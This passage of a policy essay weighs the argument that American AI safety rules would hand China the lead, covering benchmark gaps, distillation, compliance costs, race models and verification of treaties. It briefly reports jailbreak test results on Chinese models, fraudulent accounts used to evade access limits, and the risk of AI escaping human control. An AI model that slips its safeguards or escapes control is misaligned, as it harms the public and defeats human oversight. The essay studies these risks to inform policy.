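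*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), published in the Jamestown Foundation think tank's journal China Brief, argues the opposite. It says AGI has been a research goal since the 2017 plan, and that the government now expects state institutions, elite laboratories and companies to work on it together. It cites the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which it says connected frontier models to the modernisation of industry, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Transformer points out that the same plan never mentions AGI.

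Both sides can find support in China's 2026 five-year plan. The government promises in it to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", according to a translation in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. But the same short passage also covers robotics, AI agents and industry-specific models. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* takes the brief, careful wording as a sign that Beijing is still more interested in near-term uses. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

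Part of the disagreement comes from translation. Transformer notes that the Chinese term for AGI means something closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official can support that without expecting machines to become smarter than people. The Jamestown Foundation may therefore be right that the term matters in Chinese policy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke may also be right that China has no crash programme.

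Spending is better evidence than the wording of plans, and it supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Its highest estimate for Chinese government funding is $56 billion, which would bring the Chinese total to less than a quarter of American private investment. This does not prove that Beijing lacks interest, because a shortage of advanced chips would make it hard for Chinese companies to spend as much as American ones on data centres even if they had the money.

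Chinese attitudes may also be changing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language about such a risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing down. A government that comes to believe in an intelligence explosion might become more willing to agree on limits, or might decide it has to reach one first.

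The dispute over AGI matters little to the weak claim, since Chinese companies can build powerful models whatever their government believes. It matters more to the strong claim. A government that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world has more reason to speed up when American developers slow down than one that mainly wants useful AI in factories and hospitals.

### How far behind Chinese models are

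The usual way to measure the gap is to find how much earlier an American model first reached a Chinese model's test score. Raschka (2026) did this for open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index designed to compare models over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released its model on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The gap can therefore be reported as about two months or three, depending on whether it is measured at the model's release or on December 3.

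Other researchers have found larger gaps, especially on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks overall ability and several narrower ones. The British government's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, including 8 whose questions are not public.

| Source | Models and skill | Gap behind the best closed models |
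|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
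| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that the smaller figures make open models look better than they are. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, sometimes by accident, when the questions end up in its training data. Private tests are harder to prepare for, so they are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

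It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, about twice the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity, which was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. But Epoch AI's average gap for overall ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

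Chinese state media prefer to express the gap as a percentage. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Global Times, cites a Stanford report that put the performance difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. This percentage is hard to use in an argument about delay because it doesn't show how long the gap would take to close.

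All of these comparisons use released models. Raschka points out that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their real lead longer. But Anthropic says Chinese developers have also begun to keep their best models private, so China may be able to do more than its open models show.

For a particular safety rule, the gap in the relevant skill matters more than the overall gap. For example, a rule meant to stop models from helping hackers concerns the models' hacking ability, where American developers seem to be about six months ahead of Chinese ones, twice the lead that Raschka's overall figure suggests.

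### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. Anthropic cites one study's estimate that American developers would have about 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector if the United States tightened its export controls. DeepSeek reportedly had trouble when it tried to use Huawei's chips. USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, lists unstable performance, slow connections between chips and problems with Huawei's software.

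Chan credits much of China's progress to efficiency. A "mixture of experts" design saves computation by using only part of the model for each piece of text. Alibaba has halved the memory its models need through quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Chan writes that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with access to much less computing power.

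These achievements show that Chinese developers would keep making progress even if American ones slowed down. But efficiency does not necessarily give China a lasting advantage, because Chinese companies publish many of their methods and American companies can apply them to a much larger supply of chips.

### How much Chinese developers learn from American models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the clearest way Chinese progress may depend on American progress. It reduces a developer's need for human-written material and for experiments of its own. Anthropic says Chinese companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its limits on access. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from building their own supply of data.

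On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation during talks in July as a standard technique. Distillation is indeed common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

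It is clearer that Chinese companies use distillation than how much it has helped them. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan also thinks it is probably only part of the explanation, because Chinese companies have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. Anthropic has an interest in emphasising distillation, since it wants Congress to restrict the practice, and Chinese companies have an interest in playing it down.

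If distillation matters at all, the strong claim is not quite true. Suppose an American rule delays new models by three months, and Chinese developers lose one month because they have to wait for better models to learn from. The American lead shrinks by two months instead of three. The China argument would be weaker than its supporters say, but they could still object to losing two months.

Distillation also helps a follower catch up more than it helps the follower overtake. A Chinese developer that had caught up would need its own research to move ahead, because there would be no stronger American model to copy. The strong claim therefore becomes more plausible as the gap closes. It is also more plausible if the slowdown is in secret research rather than public releases, because Chinese developers can only query models they can access.

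### What China's own rules restrict

China already regulates AI in ways that slow its companies down. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to keep their output in line with "core socialist values", and some public services must also undergo security assessments and register. Its 2025 labelling rules require hidden labels in the file data of AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and in many cases visible labels too.

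These rules leave out much of what American safety laws cover. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Neither set of rules requires a plan for catastrophic risks, as California's SB 53 does. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that the government had been working on a broader AI law since mid-2023, and that a reform programme adopted in 2024 had proposed a system for overseeing AI security. The five-year plan gives safety more attention than the previous one did, but *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that the plan emphasises general institutions over specific risks.

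Chinese companies have also done less safety testing than American ones, or at least published less of it. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When US government testers used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 obeyed 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on hacking or potentially dangerous biology that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

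Beijing puts some goals ahead of fast AI development. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes a government focused on widespread use of AI that it can monitor and steer. The government has restricted imports of Nvidia's chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. *China won't win the AI race* adds that officials have publicised court rulings protecting workers whose jobs AI could do. Companies that cannot dismiss workers after automating their jobs have less reason to buy AI, so AI companies earn less.

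Chinese rules mostly restrict the content AI produces for the public and how businesses use AI. They do little to restrict research on more powerful models, so the comparison with China is a better argument against a limit on training than against a labelling law.

### What a Chinese lead would bring

The second premise is that a Chinese lead in AI would be seriously harmful. Altman warned of spying and cyberweapons, and Andreessen of the spread of Chinese surveillance. Anthropic argues in more detail that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and that powerful AI could do this work instead. Its main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities.

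The evidence of repression is strong, but it doesn't show that China needs to lead in AI for repression to get worse. Police can censor messages and recognise faces with models well behind the frontier. If the weak claim is right and China will have such models whatever the United States does, an American safety rule would make little difference to surveillance inside China, even if the rule caused the United States to lose its lead.

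Critics also object that a government's repression at home does not show that it threatens other countries. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race* wrote that authoritarianism is mostly a domestic question. A government can treat its own citizens brutally without attacking its neighbours, and democracies sometimes start wars.

The best replies are about what China does abroad, which supports the second premise better than anything about Xinjiang does. Anthropic says China uses AI to hack companies and government agencies, and that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped other autocrats suppress dissent. The Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating groups of unmanned vehicles. China also claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so a large military advantage could matter to people outside its borders.

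Cybersecurity provides the most concrete example of what a lead is worth. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A Chinese security analyst took a similar view of the American lead, writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

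But a Chinese model can be dangerous without being the best. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, including criminals with no connection to the Chinese government. An American lead gives defenders some months to prepare for attacks like these but does not prevent them.

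### How much it matters who is first

The harm from a Chinese lead also depends on how long it would last. Some people expect the first country with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to gain a permanent advantage. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that this expectation would drive both governments to launch systems they knew to be unsafe, because each would fear the other's success more than an accident.

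According to another commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, being first probably would not be decisive. Chinese developers would probably follow soon after American ones, as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions the idea of a finish line. Even Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests that one side can win for good.

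A Chinese lead might not last either. If China can stay a few months behind the United States with fewer chips, the United States could presumably stay a few months behind China with more. A temporary Chinese lead could still do serious damage, particularly in hacking or war, but it would be less disastrous than permanent domination. Believing that any lead would be permanent makes the race itself much more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a race towards it would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy.

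The risk of losing control of AI also complicates the second premise. *China won't win the AI race* suggests that a ruling party obsessed with keeping power might be quicker than Washington to stop an AI system that threatened to escape human control. The essay also cites the Chernobyl nuclear disaster to raise a good objection, that officials in authoritarian countries often hide problems because reporting them is dangerous. The poor safety results for Chinese models also count against the idea, although those tests measured whether the models would help human criminals, not whether they would escape control.

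### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some scholars think that the premise that China will build advanced AI regardless could become true because Americans keep repeating it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They worried that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or increase the risk of conflict. They considered the race at least partly real, since companies were already competing for researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead.

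By 2025, according to Transformer, Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, calling the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The article's writer was working on a paper with him, so the two are not independent sources. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the race to AGI was real but was between American companies. They noted that the international network of AI safety institutes had excluded Chinese institutions, which made cooperation harder.

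American talk of a race could persuade Chinese leaders that AGI is a decisive weapon and that they are late to pursue it. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, said in December 2025 that the Chinese government did not seem very focused on AGI, according to ChinaTalk. He feared dangerous results if that changed, because a country that starts late has to pay more to catch up.

Talk of a race could also weaken people in China who want stronger safety rules. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for those arguing for safeguards. This is one person's account, but the effect is plausible, since American companies have cited the race with China to argue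 against safety rules at home.

By Transformer's own account, American fears began after China announced its 2030 goal in 2017, which makes it hard to argue that American companies simply invented the race. *Nuclear fallacy* also implies that changing the language would not be enough, because two governments that expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage have a reason to race however they describe it.

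Talk of a race has also not prevented the two governments from discussing limits on AI. On November 20, 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese government's short account of the meeting gives little further detail. The meeting and the warning in *Qiushi* a few days earlier suggest that China is still interested in AI risk after years of talk about a race.

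The self-fulfilling theory is therefore plausible but hard to test. The best sign that Beijing had joined the race Americans describe would be a decision to pool China's computing power for a single AGI project. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether American speeches, chip controls or the power of American models had prompted it.

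## Do American rules slow American firms enough to matter?

The frontier safety laws in California and New York probably slow American developers by days, not months. A rule that capped the pace of research or stopped a company from training a model could slow them much more. The third premise, that a rule would slow US firms enough to put their lead at risk, is therefore plausible only for some rules. Even when the premise is true, rejecting the rule may be a mistake, because racing also has dangers.

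### What frontier safety laws cost

Most published estimates count hours of paperwork. Under Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies training the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take up to 15 companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each if there were 15. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all replied that this was far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that the rule could cost each developer $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

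Will Rinehart of the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a critic of New York's RAISE Act, asked several chatbots how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with it. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and these concerned the stricter draft of June 2025. But even the highest estimate equals about one and a half full-time jobs.

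The 2,810 hours of paperwork would cost about $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, the rate that economists working for California used for lawyers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model at the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations at around $100 million, so the paperwork would add about 0.3 percent. That share should shrink as models get more expensive. If the trend described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) continues, a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

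Compliance may delay firms by more than the hours they spend on paperwork. The law firm ZwillGen warns that SB 53 may require companies to overhaul their existing safety policies, since misleading statements can now lead to penalties. A cautious legal department could hold up a release while it checks every sentence. But neither California nor New York makes a developer wait for approval. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release, as part of the technical documentation that companies already publish. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, though it was endorsing the bill and so had a reason to make compliance sound easy.

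Before New York adopted the RAISE Act, Project DISCO, a blog run by CCIA, predicted that the bill would substantially discourage innovation and open-source development. It objected that developers would be liable for risks they had little ability to predict. That objection applies less to the final law, which mainly requires disclosure.

There is little experience to check these predictions against. New York's amended law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after California passed SB 53. Nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without the law, but a large slowdown is hard to reconcile with that record. Rinehart's own think tank,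 AEI, has published a more favourable view of such laws. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Rules on the use of AI

Rules on how businesses use AI cost the economy far more in total than rules on frontier developers, because they cover many more companies. California's privacy law covers about 52,000 businesses. Economists working for the state estimated that new rules under it would cost $207 million in the first year for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. The 5,000 hours that the Commerce Department expected frontier developers to spend would cost about $500,000 at the lawyers' rate of about $100 an hour. The two California rules would cost about two thousand times as much.

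Some of the larger estimates need correcting. Rinehart used the official figures to put the ten-year cost of the same two rules at $22 billion to $35 billion. But the official first-year costs plus nine years of ongoing costs come to about $2.5 billion to $4 billion, so his totals seem to be roughly ten times too high.

In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, Rinehart (2025) again used chatbots to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. The estimate was $2 million to $6 million per company over a decade. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output.

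These may be good reasons to oppose the laws. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on rules about use could burden companies throughout the economy. But most of those companies are employers, lenders and other businesses that do not train frontier models, so their added legal costs do not delay the next model from a developer such as OpenAI.

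If rules discourage businesses from buying AI, developers earn less and may invest less in research, so the rules could slow American firms indirectly. Slow adoption at home could also hurt them more directly if Brad Smith is right that the race depends mainly on whose technology the world adopts, although a Colorado law does not stop Microsoft from selling its products in Brazil. No one has published an estimate of how many months either effect would take off the American lead.

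### Europe's AI Act

American opponents of regulation often point to Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 percent to development costs. The €400,000 would be 17 percent of the development cost of a €2.4 million system, but only about half a percent of the cost of a $100 million training run for a frontier model.

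*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent figure to a 2021 study. The Act was still a draft then and did not yet include the rules for general-purpose models that apply to companies like OpenAI, so the figure is weak evidence of what those companies pay. The Act's maximum fine, €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, may affect them more, because it gives them a reason to be cautious about what they release in Europe.

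When companies such as Apple and Meta withhold AI products from the European Union, Europeans can't use them and the companies lose sales. But a company that delays a European release can still continue its research and sell the product elsewhere.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta's models have fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Many other things affect a company's progress, so the code may still slow the companies that signed it, but signing evidently did not prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from staying at the frontier.

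### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) contains the largest number in the debate over state laws. It estimates how much the federal government would save through 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper contracts. CCIA expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, lawyers and other professional services over the decade. Its own research had found that AI tools made workers 15 percent more productive. It assumed that preemption would increase these contractors' use of AI by 20 percent, raising their productivity by 3 percent, and that competition would make them pass on the savings. It gave no evidence from state laws for the 20 percent figure.

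The other $561 billion would come from higher tax revenue. CCIA took a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI would raise American GDP in 2035 by 1.5 percent, or about $660 billion. It multiplied the extra GDP in each year by 17.3 percent, the average share that the federal government collects, and added up the results.

CCIA counts everything AI is expected to add to the economy as a benefit of preemption. In its table, GDP "with federal preemption" includes the full gain from AI and the baseline includes none of it, which assumes that AI would add nothing to growth if states kept their laws. But Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, when states were free to enforce those laws and the Senate had just rejected a moratorium.

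CCIA's own assumption about contractors gives a much smaller figure. If preemption increased the economic gains from AI by 20 percent, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion. The total, which still depends on a guess, would be about $150 billion, a quarter of the published estimate.

The estimate also assumes that state laws will increasingly conflict. That is a reasonable worry for laws on the use of AI, which cover many subjects, but less so for laws on frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the differences between California's law and New York's as modest and predicts that other states will copy the two laws. CCIA wrote that preemption would help the United States beat China, but it estimated savings for the federal budget, not the effect on how fast American companies develop AI.

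### Chinese companies that sell in the United States

New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, wherever the developer is based. California's SB 53 is not limited to companies in the state, and California will probably apply it to companies that sell AI products there, according to an analysis on the legal news site JD Supra. On paper, DeepSeek and OpenAI therefore face the same duties when they sell similar models to New Yorkers.

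Many Chinese models may be exempt from California's SB 53 because their developers used less computing power than the law's threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below it, but newer Chinese models may be above it. California's technology department must report every year from 2027 on whether the threshold needs to change.

Disclosure could be a bigger change for covered Chinese developers than for American ones. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had results available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, and many of the 857 were probably too small for the state laws to cover. But both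 laws require large developers to summarise their risk assessments by the time they release a frontier model, and leading American companies were mostly doing this already.

Enforcement remains a weakness, as Lehane argued in 2025, especially against companies with no American business to protect.

### How much lead a rule uses up

Suppose a rule slows a developer's progress by a fraction *s* for *T* months. If its rival's pace doesn't change, the developer loses *s* × *T* months of its lead. But if the rival learns from the developer, for example through distillation, the rival slows down too. If the rival's slowdown is a fraction *c* of the developer's, the loss is (1 − *c*) × *s* × *T* months.

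| Illustrative rule | Slowdown (*s*) | Duration (*T*) | Lead lost if the rival does not slow (*c* = 0) | Lead lost if the rival slows a third as much (*c* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | 2% | 24 months | About half a month | About a third of a month |
| Cap on the pace of research | 25% | 12 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Complete halt to frontier development | 100% | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |

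Recent estimates of the American lead range from about three to ten months, depending on the skill and the test. Losing half a month would leave most of that lead, but losing three months could eliminate it.

Two percent is probably too high for a disclosure law. At a company with 1,000 researchers, 2,810 hours of paperwork is about 0.14 percent of their working time, even if the researchers do it all themselves. Over two years, that would delay the company by about one day. To cause a one-month delay over the same period, a law would have to slow progress by more than 4 percent, roughly the same as losing 42 of the 1,000 researchers.

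Laws can last much longer than two years, however. A 2 percent slowdown would delay firms by 2.4 months over a decade, and the delays from several small rules could add up to a large one. An opponent of regulation can reasonably ask legislators to count the combined effect, though this is an argument for estimating how much each rule slows firms instead of rejecting them all.

The China argument is strongest against rules that can stop development or release, such as SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky models and the FRONTIER Act's suspension orders. Even without renewal, a suspension order could halt work on a model for about four and a half months, which could erase the American lead in some skills. But a country might be safer losing its lead than continuing to develop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

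### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its probability of success. If it fails, every team suffers a disaster.

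The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8. The runner-up could win only by lowering its own safety level below 0.4, which would give it less than a 40 percent chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has an 80 percent chance of an outcome it values half as much as its own success. That is worth the same to it as a 40 percent chance of its own success, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win.

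If the enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4, and the probability of disaster rises from 20 to 60 percent.

This partly supports the China argument. A larger lead makes the leader safer, and a rule that forced the leader to take more precautions than its lead allowed could tempt a reckless rival to overtake it. But the lead makes the world safer only because the leader uses it to take precautions. At an enmity of 1, the leader slows down until it is only just ahead of a rival that takes none. A country that rejected every safety rule to protect its lead would give up this benefit. Amodei's September proposal, that American companies slow down by no more than their lead, is close to what the leader does in the model.

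A country can also reduce the danger without affecting its lead. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average probability of disaster is 67 percent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 42 percent, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 83 percent. American companies race each other as well as China, so competition at home could be dangerous even if China dropped out.

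The rules in dispute don't quite fit either of the model's assumptions, which are that the first team to finish wins everything and that every precaution slows a team down. Publishing a safety plan takes little time, and storing an AI system's weights securely could even help the leading team by making the weights harder to steal.

### Why the reasons for racing may favour cooperation

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to survive. They argue that these assumptions, which make a race seem necessary, also make it extremely dangerous.

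A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. An AI capable of defeating a superpower's military would also threaten the country that built it if its developers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could become powerful enough to ignore courts and elections.

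Katzke and Futerman argue that if racing is this dangerous, governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would prefer to hold back if the other did too, and races only because it fears that the other will race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold is sensitive to the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9.5 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than two in three. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice however much a country trusted its rival.

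Another of their examples shows why the first premise matters. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider China's success as bad as losing control, they will build it. But if an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to 5 percent, waiting would be safer. Someone who treats China's progress as certain never considers that an agreement could reduce the risk.

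*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

These arguments are about an agreement between governments on superintelligence, and they do not show that a particular state law is worthwhile. They are also weaker against someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be harmful but temporary, because that person does not assume a decisive advantage.

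### Verification and compounding leads

An agreement works only if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Katzke and Futerman cite research on a common obstacle to arms control, which is that inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and a country uses it everywhere. Both are true of AI in general, so Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI is unlikely to work.

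Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because developing it would require enormous data centres visible to satellites. Governments could also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips. But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a much more capable model. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. This is a serious concern because Chinese developers have already managed to do more with less computing power.

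Another objection is that small leads may compound. The formula *s* × *T* gives every month of lead equal value, but AI that helps with AI research could make progress accelerate. A developer with a three-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. A country could then lose an important advantage through a short delay, and the leader might use that advantage to attract more money and chips or to interfere with its rival's work.

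Large slowdowns become riskier as AI research is automated, which is a good reason to estimate delays more carefully. But a disclosure law that delays a developer by one day in two years would still matter little. Even if capability doubled every month, a day's delay would make a difference of only about 2 percent. Rapid progress would also leave developers less time to find out whether they could control each new model. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when losing control of it is most likely.
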